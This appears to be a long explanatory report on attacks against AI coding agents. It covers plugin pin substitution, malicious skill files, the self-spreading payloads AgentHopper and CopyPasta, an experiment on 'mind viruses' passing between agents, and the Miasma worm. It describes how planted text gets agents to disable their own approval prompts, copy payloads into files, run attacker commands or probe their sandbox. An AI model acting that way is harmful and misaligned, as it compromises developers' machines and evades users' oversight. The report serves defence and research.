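Air Security calls Plugin4Shell a zero-click flaw because the victim does not have to do anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that automatic updates repeat the faulty lookup. When a marketplace moves a plugin's pin to a new version, each agent with the plugin fetches it again, and the owner can then substitute other code. Users who installed the plugin months earlier, after a proper review, receive the attacker's version.

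The marketplace still has to update the pin, so an attacker cannot reach existing users whenever they like. This is only a modest obstacle, because plugins change often and an attacker who controls one can submit a harmless update for approval.

The attacker must also control the plugin's repository. They may have written the plugin themselves, stolen a maintainer's account or taken over a repository that changed hands. The repository must be on a server that allows names that look like commit hashes. Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers accept these names, but GitHub refuses them.

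By Air Security's own account, the version of the attack that works on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot fails if the plugin is on GitHub. This makes the threat considerably narrower than its claim that anyone whose coding agent installs plugins from a marketplace is exposed. A company that keeps internal plugins on its own Git server may be more exposed than one that uses only public plugins from GitHub, although the attacker would first need write access to that server.

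### Evidence that attackers could use it

Air Security built working exploits against all four agents, which makes Plugin4Shell a laboratory demonstration. There are no public reports of criminals using it.

Air Security cites two of its earlier projects as evidence that the other steps are practical. In one, a plugin it had built spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was taken down. In the other, which it calls SkillJacking, it counted 925 skills in active use that had been taken from their original maintainers. Those skills reached 134,000 agents. Help Net Security does not make clear whether criminals took them over or the researchers did so as a demonstration.

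These results show that strangers' plugins can become popular and that plugins can change owners. Air Security says that together they prove the chain "end to end", but neither project used Plugin4Shell. The accounts also omit how many of the affected plugins were pinned or on servers that permit the attack, so the 134,000 agents are not a count of machines that Plugin4Shell could have reached.

Air Security also sells protection, so it has a commercial interest in its claim that companies using its marketplace and filter were not affected. The company also says that no marketplace can guarantee protection by itself. Both statements can be true if the filter blocks the substituted code.

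### Fixes and the argument over GitHub

Air Security found the flaw in May 2026 and told the four vendors in June. The table shows the status as of 27 September, when Digital Matters compared Air Security's account with the vendors' pages.

| Agent | Fix | Date and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix to Air Security on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Air Security verified the fix on 12 August; the change log mentions it |
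| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No matching entry in the change log |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch it |

Claude Code users had a fixed version three months before the flaw became public, and most had probably installed it by then because Claude Code updates itself by default. Users who had turned off automatic updates had no obvious reason to upgrade, because the release notes for 2.1.179 mention connection problems, scrolling and plugin loading speed, but not the missing check. OpenAI's change log was clearer and included the entry "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts".

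None of the four vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number to alert security teams.

GitHub disputes how much Copilot needs a fix. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub says its platform already prevents anyone from creating branches or tags (two kinds of name in Git) that imitate commit hashes. The researchers reply that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories hosted outside GitHub.

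Both points are correct. GitHub's rule protects people using Copilot, or old versions of Claude Code or Codex, when their plugins are hosted on GitHub. It doesn't protect an agent that fetches a plugin from another company's server. Copilot allows this, so it provides less protection than GitHub's documentation describes. If Copilot checked that the version it received was the pinned one, the protection would cover every host, and users would be unaffected as long as the versions matched.

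Google's decision means Gemini CLI users must either switch to another product or keep the flaw. Google moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June. Digital Matters describes Gemini CLI as retired for most users, and Help Net Security calls it deprecated altogether. Neither reports a plan to patch it. GitHub's naming rule may not help those who stay, because the flaw in Gemini CLI works differently.

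Antigravity does not have the pinning system that the attack depends on, so moving there removes this flaw. Without some equivalent, though, users don't have the assurance that pinning was meant to provide, which is that today's plugin is the one a reviewer approved last month.

Until every agent makes the comparison, Digital Matters advises organisations to control who can add plugin sources and to find out which repositories their pins refer to. Turning off automatic plugin updates would close the zero-click route, but it would also delay security fixes, and new installations could still receive substituted code.

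### When the reviewed version is already malicious

Pinning cannot help if the plugin or skill was malicious when the marketplace accepted it. *SkillGate* (2026) describes one such campaign, ClawHavoc, which distributed password-stealing programs through fake productivity skills on ClawHub, a public registry, in February 2026. Researchers reported 1,184 malicious packages, about a fifth of the skills listed there.

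*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a far lower count, from a survey that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16 per cent. Snyk's higher figure also included dangerous mistakes by honest authors, and the ClawHavoc figure covers one registry during one campaign. A developer's chance of installing a malicious skill also depends on which skills people download, so none of these percentages measures it.

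Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, studied what happens after a malicious skill arrives. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose engineers were starting to use coding agents. The engineers found skills in public marketplaces, cloned them along with open-source projects and copied them between internal repositories. Skills rarely went through the checks the company applied to other software.

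The researchers took 471 attack commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library for testing security defences, and had six language models write a harmless-sounding description for each, producing 2,826 malicious skill files. They put each file in a test project alongside ordinary skills and asked Gemini CLI and Qwen Code to build a simple web app. Both agents could act without approval and had two minutes. Gemini CLI ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen Code ran Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Plus.

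An attack counted as successful if the agent said it would run the planted command or confirmed that it had. Three small language models served as judges. They read each transcript and voted, and each had to quote a line supporting its verdict. A further rule added cases where the agent had plainly committed to running the command but two of the three judges had missed it.

| Result | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
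|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Success by majority vote | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Success after the added rule | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| Estimate based on human checks | 95.5% | 70.9% |
| Range between individual judges | 87.8–96.9% | 22.4–94.8% |
| Runs in which the agent recognised the attack | 17 | 95 |

These rates mostly measure stated intentions. A separate check for commands that had actually run found only one across all 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the two-minute limit and a restrictive test environment, which they say typically stopped the agent after it had announced its plan. They may be right, but they also say that two minutes was enough in preliminary runs for agents to start or decline the command. The study is good evidence that the agents accepted the planted instruction, but much weaker evidence of how often the attacker's command would have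 run.

AIShellJack counted only commands that the agent ran, so its success rates can't be compared directly with these.

The gap between Gemini CLI and Qwen Code also needs careful interpretation, because the judges agreed about Qwen Code no more often than chance would produce. Gemini CLI tended to state that it would run the command. Qwen Code often mentioned the step and then moved on to the web app, so the judges had to guess whether it would run the command. One of the researchers labelled 180 of the disputed Qwen Code transcripts without seeing the votes. The majority verdict matched those labels well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This supports the overall rate for Qwen Code, although the labels came from one person.

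Some of the difference appears to be real. When the planted command was meant to send data out of the machine, Gemini CLI still accepted it in 95.5 per cent of runs, but Qwen Code in only 38.5 per cent. In 74 runs Qwen Code declined the step because it had nothing to do with building a web app, a reason Gemini CLI never gave. An agent that stays close to the user's request can avoid some attacks without recognising them as attacks. The agents explicitly recognised an attack in only 112 runs, or 2 per cent of the total.

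Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound on the risk, because they presented the commands in one simple way and an attacker could try better ones. But the test setup also raised the rates, because the user told the agent to review the available skills before starting and nobody had to approve anything.

Of the 2,826 files, Gemini CLI accepted 2,705 and Qwen Code accepted 2,081, so at least 1,960 (69 per cent) worked against both. It made little difference which model had written the description. An attacker could use a free model to write one skill and expect it to influence agents from two companies, without knowing much about either.

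### One package format for many agents

In August 2026 the Agent Plugins 1.0 specification set out a package format for use across vendors. Barbaste and colleagues' comparison of eleven agents had already shown that products were converging on common formats.

A common format lets plugin authors publish one package instead of one for each agent. Users can keep their plugins when they switch agents, which matters when a vendor retires one, as Google is doing with Gemini CLI. A company whose teams use different agents can maintain one internal catalogue for all of them.

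A common package format saves work for attackers too. ClawHavoc used a single registry, but an attacker could offer a malicious package in such a format to users of every agent that supports it.

Defenders also benefit, because a security team can write one scanner and keep one list of approved packages. If different agents identify a package by the same hash, a warning about that hash applies to all of them, and an organisation can search every machine for it. At present, a team may have to work out where each product stores its plugins and how it records their versions.

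These benefits depend on agents checking that the code they install matches the pin. A specification can require this check, but each vendor still has to implement it correctly. Four vendors offered pinning, and all four omitted the check. A shared test in which a repository deliberately offers the wrong version would reveal the omission more reliably than relying on a statement that a product supports pinning.

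Vendors could also use a shared library to install packages, so that only one implementation had to be correct. A mistake in that library would affect every agent that used it, including any that no longer received updates.

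## AgentHopper and instructions that copy themselves

Text planted in one repository normally reaches only the agents that open that repository. A self-copying payload can spread further, because each machine it compromises puts the text into more repositories. Two laboratory demonstrations from late summer 2025 showed this with coding agents. In AgentHopper, a conventional program does the copying once an agent has started it, while in CopyPasta the agent copies the text itself as it edits files.

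### One text for four products

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series called the Month of AI Bugs on his blog, Embrace The Red. For a few weeks, several popular coding agents had flaws that let planted text run any program on the developer's machine, and Rehberger wondered whether a single virus could use them all. The last post in the series, *AgentHopper*, describes the virus he built, which worked against GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's Kiro editor and the coding agent Amp. The vendors had fixed all four flaws by the time he published the post.

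The cycle starts when an agent reads the planted text in a repository. The text gets the model to exploit the flaw in that agent, then download and start AgentHopper. The program searches the machine for other Git repositories, writes the same text into them and pushes the changes to GitHub. When another developer pulls one of those repositories and an agent reads the altered file, that developer's machine downloads AgentHopper too. Rehberger compares this to the viruses that once spread between Amiga computers on floppy disks.

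The attack needs the model only once on each machine. After that, a conventional program copies the text, which avoids the risk that a model might refuse, forget or reword it. But the program also gives defenders familiar behavior to look for, since few developers' tools are downloaded and then immediately alter every repository they can find. The attack also depends on the server that supplies the program. If someone took it down, the text would remain in the repositories but could no longer spread this way.

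The second developer may use a different coding agent from the first, which would stop an attack written only for Copilot. Rehberger dealt with this through conditional instructions, which give separate directions for each product, and the model follows the ones for the product it is running in. He had used the idea a little over a year earlier against Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that reads email. Its standing instructions included details such as the user's name and job title, so one planted text could tell it to do different things for different people.

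Conditional instructions weaken the defence of giving a company's teams different agents so that no single flaw affects everyone. AgentHopper's four targets did not need to share a flaw, only to read text from a repository and act on it. The attacker still needs a working flaw in each product at the same time, and each fix protects one more product from the text.

### Three agents that changed their own settings

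Three of the four attacks began with the agent editing a settings file. Copilot changed the editor's settings so that its actions no longer needed approval. Kiro added all shell commands to the list it could run without approval. In both products, the agent could write to the file that controlled the approval prompt, so a misled model could turn the prompt off before doing anything that would have triggered it.

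Amp's agent added a fake MCP server to its settings, and the server was a program that downloaded AgentHopper. The planted text didn't have to loosen any rule about commands here, because Amp normally starts the servers in its settings.

Amazon Q was the exception. Its agent ran a common search command with an option that starts another program. A check based only on the command's name will miss that option. Elad Meged later got past Claude Code's checks with a similar option in Git.

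According to Embrace The Red, letting an agent escape its limits by changing its own configuration is a common design flaw that vendors could easily fix and could have caught while planning the product. Not all vendors have fixed it. In the planted-file case that Help Net Security reported in October 2026, more than a year after AgentHopper, Codex changed its own machine-wide settings before it installed the attacker's package. Protected settings would have blocked the configuration change in both cases.

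AgentHopper shows that the whole cycle can work, but it gives little evidence of how fast such a virus would spread. Rehberger reports no success rates, and the program never spread unattended because he built in a safety switch that required his approval before it altered each repository. He was worried by how easily he had built it with an AI system's help.

He advises developers to put a passphrase on the keys they use to log in to GitHub and sign their work, so that a program can't silently push changes with them. He also recommends branch protection, sandboxes and narrower permissions for agents. GitHub and the makers of security software for company computers are better placed than any one developer to notice the same change appearing in many repositories, and he hopes they are watching for it.

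### When the agent does the copying

On 4 September 2025 the AI security company HiddenLayer published CopyPasta, a payload that needs no separate program to copy it. CopyPasta poses as a software licence that the agent must include in every file it creates or edits (Yeung, *Prompts Gone Viral*, 2025). An agent that accepts this will spread the text during its normal work.

Yeung hid the text in a comment in the README of a template project. The comment was visible in the raw file but not in the formatted page that most people read. When he asked Cursor to create a new project from the template, it followed the hidden instructions and added a harmless line of code. It also copied the comment into the new project's README, so the project could infect the next agent that worked on it. Windsurf, Kiro and the open-source agent Aider also copied the text to new files.

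Yeung attributes much of this to the model's role. A coding assistant should take licences seriously, because leaving out a required notice can cause legal trouble. The explanation is plausible, but he doesn't compare the licence with other disguises or say how often the attack succeeded.

CopyPasta is harder to fix than AgentHopper because it doesn't need to bypass the approval prompt, since the agent is editing files that the user asked it to edit. A vendor can protect settings files, but it can't stop an agent from adding comments to source code. The failure happens before the edit, when the model accepts text from a README as a binding requirement.

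It is also easier to see because the payload changes many files at once, and a developer who reviews the proposed edits may wonder why each file has gained a long comment. Yeung adds that some interfaces display the text as the agent writes it, which gives the user a chance to stop it. He says Morris II, an earlier demonstration in which planted text spread between email assistants, had a very high success rate in theory, but people usually check emails before an assistant sends them. Developers also check code, though a large edit from a coding agent gets less attention per line than a short email does.

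AgentHopper pushed its changes immediately, whereas the text CopyPasta copies leaves the machine only when the developer commits the work and shares it. CopyPasta therefore spreads more slowly, but its text arrives in a colleague's project as part of a change the colleague wanted.

### An experiment on spread between agents

Neither demonstration measured how well a payload survives several rounds of copying. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured this for payloads that spread through messages between agents. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that causes the agents adopting it to pass it on. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and two of the four researchers are Anthropic staff.

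The researchers used a language model to write variants of the payloads, tested how well each one spread, and had the model revise the best. The results therefore apply to optimised payloads, and an attacker's first attempt would probably do worse.

One experiment used a team of six coding agents with a shared workspace and a queue of programming tasks. The researchers planted an idea in one agent's standing instructions and allowed that agent only to send messages. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI systems over people. After 30 turns, a language model read the other agents' memory files and judged whether each had adopted the idea.

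The harmless ideas spread more easily. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Infected Gemini agents abandoned their tasks, and some wrote programs to insert the text into other files. The text had at first relied on persuasion, but these programs copied it by conventional means, much like Rehberger's. More serious actions were rare, though in one trial out of 20 an agent tried to contact the cloud service behind its sandbox.

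Spread dropped sharply when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to infect the others. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied this problem with a chain of agents that met in pairs. Each agent had ten turns, after which the harness erased its conversation and kept only its files. An infected agent then met a new one. One file, the identity file, described the agent's character and goals, and the agent could edit it. The harness copied this file into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session. The design follows OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

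For the chain, the researchers evolved four payloads that made agents take an action. The mildest created a text file with an advertisement. The other three secretly changed how Git worked, deleted the user's files, or ran an installation script from an unknown source. The table gives their results.

| Where the infected agent stored the payload | Passed it on | Failed to pass it on | New agent did not take it up |
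|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files in the workspace | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The difference between 55 and 17 per cent comes from infected agents that never brought up the payload. The new agents don't explain it, since they resisted slightly less often in the last row. When the payload was in an ordinary file, the infected agent often overlooked or dismissed it in the next session. The identity file, like an instruction file, was always in the conversation.

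According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, if each contact infects a new agent with probability p, the payload tends to spread exponentially when an infected agent meets more than 1/p others. That threshold is about two contacts at an infection rate of 55 per cent and about six at 17 per cent. Infected agents stored the payload in the identity file 88 per cent of the time, so the combined rate was about 50 per cent.

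The ideas changed as they spread because agents summarised them in their own words. After several rounds, a payload might still be spreading with little of the original ideology left. The payloads that lasted best included an instruction for each agent to copy them exactly. AgentHopper doesn't have this problem because a program makes identical copies.

### What stopped the spread

Adding a paragraph to the identity file that warned about self-spreading ideas had the largest effect. It made the agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to evolve payloads against the warning. Warned agents often persuaded the infected agent to clean its own file.

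Explicit security rules protected Codex much less in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where the malicious code had often run before the agent gave a warning. A mind virus spreads only if the model knowingly adopts and repeats it, so a model that recognises the pattern can refuse. A warning might also help against CopyPasta, which relies on the model repeating the text, but nobody appears to have tested this. A warning would not stop AgentHopper once its program was running.

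Susceptibility also depended on the model. In the chain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune, and even the first agent deleted the payload from its identity file and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, although both had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team. A model can reject an openly harmful idea and still accept a harmful action that the payload presents as useful. Anthropic has an interest in Sonnet doing well, but the paper also reports that Haiku spread all four harmful or unwanted actions, and the code is public.

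Agents that had other work to do spread the payload less, mostly because the work distracted them and they didn't mention it, so busy coding agents should be safer than the idle ones in the default chain. Telling agents that they were on a social network also made them more suspicious. When the researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, the evolved payloads failed to spread through its posts. They got moderate spread only with Gemini 3 Flash and a hybrid payload, whose installation script overwrote the agent's identity file directly. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at this kind of attack but no evidence that any was very successful.

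Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are "a real but currently limited risk". Creating one takes considerable effort, and it may fail on another model or in another setting. An attacker also seldom needs one, since compromising one agent in a team usually gives access to the machine they all share. The risk could grow as companies give different permissions to specialised agents, because an attacker may only be able to reach the agent with valuable permissions by spreading through the others. Cleaning up would then be difficult too, as any agent left infected could reinfect the others.

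This reassurance applies to persuasion between agents, and less well to AgentHopper, where the agents never exchange messages and a repository connects developers who may not know each other. The hybrid payload, the closest thing in the study to AgentHopper, succeeded where pure persuasion had failed.

### How many machines each machine infects

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number, R, for the average number of people that one infected person infects. For a payload that spreads through repositories, R is the product of three numbers:

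R = repositories altered per infected machine × new agents that open each one × chance that each of those agents is infected

If R is above one, each round of infections tends to be larger than the last, and if it is below one, the spread dies out. Nobody has measured these three numbers for a coding-agent virus, so the figures that follow are invented.

If an infected machine alters 5 repositories, 4 new agents open each one, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of infection, the machine causes an average of R = 5 × 4 × 0.1 = 2 new infections. At that rate, an outbreak that starts with one machine would cause roughly 1,000 new infections in its tenth round.

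| Situation | Repositories altered | New agents per repository | Chance of infection | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5 | 4 | 10% | 2.0 |
| The text works on only one of four equally common products | 5 | 4 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Three of the five repositories refuse direct pushes | 2 | 4 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Maintainers remove the text after one new agent has opened each repository | 5 | 1 | 10% | 0.5 |

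The second row shows how much conditional instructions help an attacker. A text that works on one product in four has an R of 0.5 and soon disappears. If the attacker can make it work equally well on all four, R rises to 2 with the same developers and repositories.

Blocking direct pushes reduces the first number. Branch protection can make a code host refuse changes that go straight to a project's main version, so a program like AgentHopper would have to propose them for review instead. If three of the five repositories have it, R falls to 0.8. Some machines would still be infected, but the expected total, including the first, is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5, and the spread then ends. In general, defenders have to block more than 1 − 1/R of the spread to end it, which is more than half when R is 2 and more than four-fifths when R is 5.

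The share has to be a share of spread, not of repositories, because some repositories have many more users than others. Suppose one of the five repositories reaches 16 new agents and the other four reach one each, for the same total of 20. If only the four quiet ones refuse direct pushes, R is still 16 × 0.1 = 1.6. If only the busy one refuses them, R drops to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

Such a block would do little to stop CopyPasta. The developer publishes the infected files deliberately and can send them through review like any other change, so whether it spreads depends on whether the reviewer notices the text.

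The formula also leaves out time. An R of 2 could mean a doubling every hour or every month, depending on how often people open the repositories. That speed determines whether vendors can release a fix before the payload spreads far. Time also affects the second number, since a repository that stays infected for longer reaches more agents.

R is an average, and a single outbreak can differ from it. If the number of machines that each infected machine infects follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent chance events) with an average of 2, the spread still dies out by chance about 20 per cent of the time. Even with an R below one, a payload can do great damage if it happens to reach the maintainer of a popular template early.

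The multiplication also assumes that there are always new agents to infect. Colleagues tend to open the same few repositories, so a payload inside one company would soon reach machines it had already compromised. One machine's chance of infection is also not independent of another's, because an attack tends to succeed or fail on all machines with the same version and settings.

Finally, the formula covers only spread through pushes to repositories. A program that cannot push to a repository may still find a package-publishing token on the same machine, and real worms have used such tokens to spread.

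## The Miasma worm and the real attacks before it

In July 2025, a month before Johann Rehberger published AgentHopper, an attacker added code to Amazon's official Q extension for VS Code, which had more than 900,000 installs. Amazon traced the break-in to a GitHub token with too many permissions in the extension's build configuration. The added code would have started Amazon's agent with approvals switched off and told it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the altered version and withdrew it within days. It said a syntax error had kept the instruction from running and no customer had lost anything. Without that error, the user's files would have been safe only if the model had refused the instruction.

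In August, attackers got further with Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. For about five hours, npm offered malicious versions that ran a program on installation. The program looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on the machine and prompted them to find files likely to contain secrets. It then posted what it had collected in public repositories under the victims' accounts. *Miasma Worm*, by SafeDep, a company that tracks malicious packages, reports 2,180 compromised GitHub accounts and 7,200 exposed repositories. Some agents refused the request, but the program also collected GitHub and npm tokens by conventional means, so the attackers could still get those when an agent refused.

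In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw spent about a week attacking the build pipelines of well-known open-source projects. It described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, though outsiders can't tell how much of the work a model did. StepSecurity, a company that protects build pipelines, reported that the attacker ran its own code in at least four projects. The worst hit was Trivy, a widely used security scanner, where the attacker stole a token and deleted releases.

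Someone, probably using the same stolen access, also published an altered Trivy extension for code editors. The security company Socket found that the extension tried to start five agents at once, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with permission to act without approval and a prompt to search the machine and report what they found. Trivy's maintainers removed the extension, and there is no public count of the machines searched.

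Another of hackerbot-claw's targets used Claude Code to review pull requests. The attacker replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to make unauthorised changes. Claude Code identified the text as prompt injection, refused to follow it and warned the maintainers. One refusal is weak evidence of how often such attacks fail. The successful break-ins by hackerbot-claw exploited ordinary mistakes in workflows, so no model had a chance to refuse.

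### From Shai-Hulud to Red Hat

Miasma is a worm, a program that spreads itself from one victim to the next. iThome's *Miasma蠕蟲原始碼外洩，供應鏈攻擊工具包現身GitHub* traces it to Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025. Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to infect more packages and repositories. In May 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP published Shai-Hulud's source code. Variants soon followed, of which Miasma became the best known.

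The Miasma worm's first known victim was the software company Red Hat. A malicious VS Code extension had compromised a GitHub account with access to Red Hat's code, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). On 29 May an attacker used that account to put malicious code into 32 packages. The attacker also changed settings files in the repositories to infect the computers of other developers who opened those repositories.

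Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions of the 32 packages. iThome reports that the packages were infected in 72 seconds on 1 June. npm started the worm automatically whenever someone installed a malicious version. Together, the packages averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Snyk's *Miasma supply chain attack* (2026). Red Hat removed the malicious versions, found none in its released products, and closed the incident on 17 June.

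A second wave came on 3 June. One part published 57 malicious npm packages in more than 286 versions. The other pushed the worm directly into GitHub repositories, as SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes, so developers could be at risk without installing anything.

### One program, five ways to start it

In one well-documented case, the attacker added the worm to mantine-datatable, a JavaScript project, and pointed five features of ordinary developer tools at it.

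| Tool | What started the worm | The model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A hook at the start of a session | None |
| Gemini CLI | A hook at the start of a session | None |
| VS Code | A task that ran when the folder opened | None |
| npm | A replaced test script | None, unless an agent ran the tests |
| Cursor | A project rule that asked the model to run the program | The model had to comply |

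Only the Cursor route relied on persuading the model. In the other four cases, the tool did what it was designed to do. The Cursor rule presented the program as a necessary part of project setup and applied to whatever file the user was working on. SafeDep gives no figure for how often the model complied.

AgentHopper needed conditional instructions for the model and an unpatched flaw in each of its four targets, but Miasma needed neither. Each tool loads its own settings and ignores the rest, so the attacker could include a launcher for every tool, and only the one for the victim's tool would run. No security update would have closed these routes, because the vendors regard automatic hooks and tasks as features.

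SafeDep says the worm ran "with no further interaction" once a developer opened the folder, which overstates the case a little. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, published the same week, says most of these features run only after a one-time trust prompt. The prompt could protect someone opening the project for the first time. It probably did less for regular contributors, who had already trusted the folder, because a tool that remembers the answer may not ask again when an update adds a new hook.

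Miasma gained more launchers over time. The Red Hat version targeted Claude Code and VS Code, and the June wave added Gemini CLI and Cursor. Other infected repositories had launchers for Composer and Bundler, which install packages for PHP and Ruby.

According to Tenable, the worm also searched the developer's home directory for agent settings and added a hook there. The hook would remain even if the developer deleted the infected project, and it could start the worm in later sessions.

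### How stolen credentials carried it onward

Miasma collected credentials for GitHub, npm, the large cloud services and the developer's own servers. On a laptop, it also took browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. In a build pipeline, it read secrets from the memory of the process that ran the job, so hiding them from the job's output did not protect them.

The worm then tested what each credential could do. If it found an npm token, it could download the victim's packages, add itself and publish new versions. If it found a GitHub token, it could push itself and its launchers into the repositories that token had write access to. The worm stole more credentials from developers who installed those packages or opened those repositories.

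SafeDep reconstructed one turn of this cycle from timestamps. At 22:38:26 UTC on 3 June, an attacker-controlled account created a repository for stolen data. Twenty-five seconds later, the first malicious change arrived in mantine-datatable. Within another 49 seconds, the worm had reached all five affected projects belonging to mantine-datatable's maintainer, GitHub user icflorescu.

According to GitHub's logs, the attacker used a token created in January. The maintainer had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but the January token still worked because he had not revoked the broader authorisation behind it. SafeDep thinks the token probably leaked in an earlier attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. A developer could therefore pass the worm on weeks after cleaning the machine that had leaked the token.

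The worm also disguised its changes. SafeDep examined 808 malicious commits on 11 June, and all but three carried the real maintainer's name and email address. Git lets anyone put any name and date on a commit, and the worm set dates from 2013 to 2026 to match the history of each branch (a parallel line of work in a repository). Maintainers often cleaned the main branch and missed the others. The Helm chart for the testing platform MeterSphere, for example, had the worm removed from its main branch on 8 June, but three other branches still contained it on 11 June.

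SafeDep's scan on 11 June found 123 infected repositories belonging to 56 accounts, or about 2.2 per account. The true average was probably higher, because some owners had already cleaned up. This average is a rough figure for one number missing from any estimate of how fast such a worm spreads. The scan does not show how many developers opened each repository or how many of them the worm infected.

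### Seventy-three repositories in 105 seconds

Microsoft lost control of one project before Miasma appeared. Within 35 minutes on 19 May, attackers uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask to PyPI, the public library of Python code. Durabletask is a Microsoft package for running long tasks in the cloud.

Kurmi (2026) reports in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that on 5 June an attacker used the same contributor's account to push a commit to the Azure/durabletask repository. The commit was dated March 2020 and its message described a code change, but it changed no source code. It added the worm and launchers for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. Pires, Zi and colleagues (2026) describe the same backdated commit in *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories*.

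Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* lists them all, with times between 16:00:50 and 16:02:35 UTC. Only an automated process could have disabled that many in 105 seconds.

SafeDep found the worm's launchers in two of the 73 repositories, Azure/durabletask and Azure-Samples/llm-fine-tuning. There appears to be no comparable public evidence for the other 71, although many accounts, including Pires and colleagues' title, describe all 73 as compromised. OpenSourceMalware noticed that the list included unrelated material, such as documentation for Windows drivers, and concluded that GitHub had chosen repositories by owner rather than by whether they were infected.

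SafeDep may have missed infections among the 71 because it relied on GitHub's code search, which covers only default branches, and Miasma often hid on other branches. But being on the list is not evidence of infection, so the safest description is that two repositories were infected and 71 were disabled as a precaution or for reasons Microsoft has not explained.

Microsoft's statement fits that description. It told Expert Insights, in *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), that it had "temporarily removed some repositories" while it investigated potentially malicious content. By 9 June it had reviewed and restored them all, and had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded content from the affected repositories. SafeDep found both infected repositories clean on 11 June.

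The takedown disrupted people the worm had never reached. One of the disabled repositories contained an action that other projects' pipelines call to deploy software to Azure, and those pipelines failed until the repository came back.

### Why valid accounts and attestations did not stop it

GitHub accepted the stolen tokens because they were still valid. Icflorescu's account had a password and two-factor authentication, but the attacker never had to log in, so GitHub checked neither.

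A provenance attestation is a signed record of which repository and workflow built a package. It is often used with trusted publishing, in which a maintainer registers a workflow with npm. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it an identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that these credentials replace the long-lived publishing tokens that thieves could steal and reuse.

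The Red Hat packages went through this process. The attacker changed the source, Red Hat's genuine pipeline built it, and the resulting attestation correctly named Red Hat's repository. Verifying the attestation would have shown where the package came from, but not who had changed the code or whether they should have been able to.

| Attack | What the attacker controlled | What a provenance check could reveal |
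|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | Cached files that the genuine release workflow loaded | The genuine repository and workflow |
| durabletask on PyPI, May | A stolen publishing token | No pipeline run that matched the release |
| Red Hat, June | An account that could change the source | The genuine repository and workflow |

Akamai reports that in the TanStack attack, a stranger's pull request placed malicious files in a cache shared with the release workflow. Eight hours later a maintainer merged an unrelated change, and the release workflow loaded the files. The attacker had not altered the publishing workflow or stolen an npm token, and the packages passed the attestation check.

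Checking provenance would have helped more against the durabletask upload. OpenSourceMalware found no GitHub tag, release or pipeline run for the malicious versions, so a user who required a matching build could have rejected them.

SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* found that the worm could produce valid attestations for the packages it republished, but only with an identity token from a pipeline. Microsoft also calls these attestations "forged", which can mislead because it suggests a fake signature. A stolen npm token was enough to publish a package without an attestation, so requiring attestations could have blocked some of the worm's spread through npm, though not the releases that came through a compromised pipeline. The code also contained ways to make a project's own pipeline publish the worm using only a stolen GitHub token.

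Users can also check whether the attestation names the repository they expect. This check would have caught an attack that Bloom Security demonstrated on its own packages, in which a stranger took over a repository name that a maintainer had abandoned. The attestation was valid but named the stranger's repository. GitHub says it has fixed this flaw, and nobody knows whether criminals used it. The check would not have helped with Red Hat or TanStack, where the attestations named the right repository.

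None of this applied to the worm's GitHub route, because a developer who clones a repository receives no package and so has no package attestation to check.

### Variants after June

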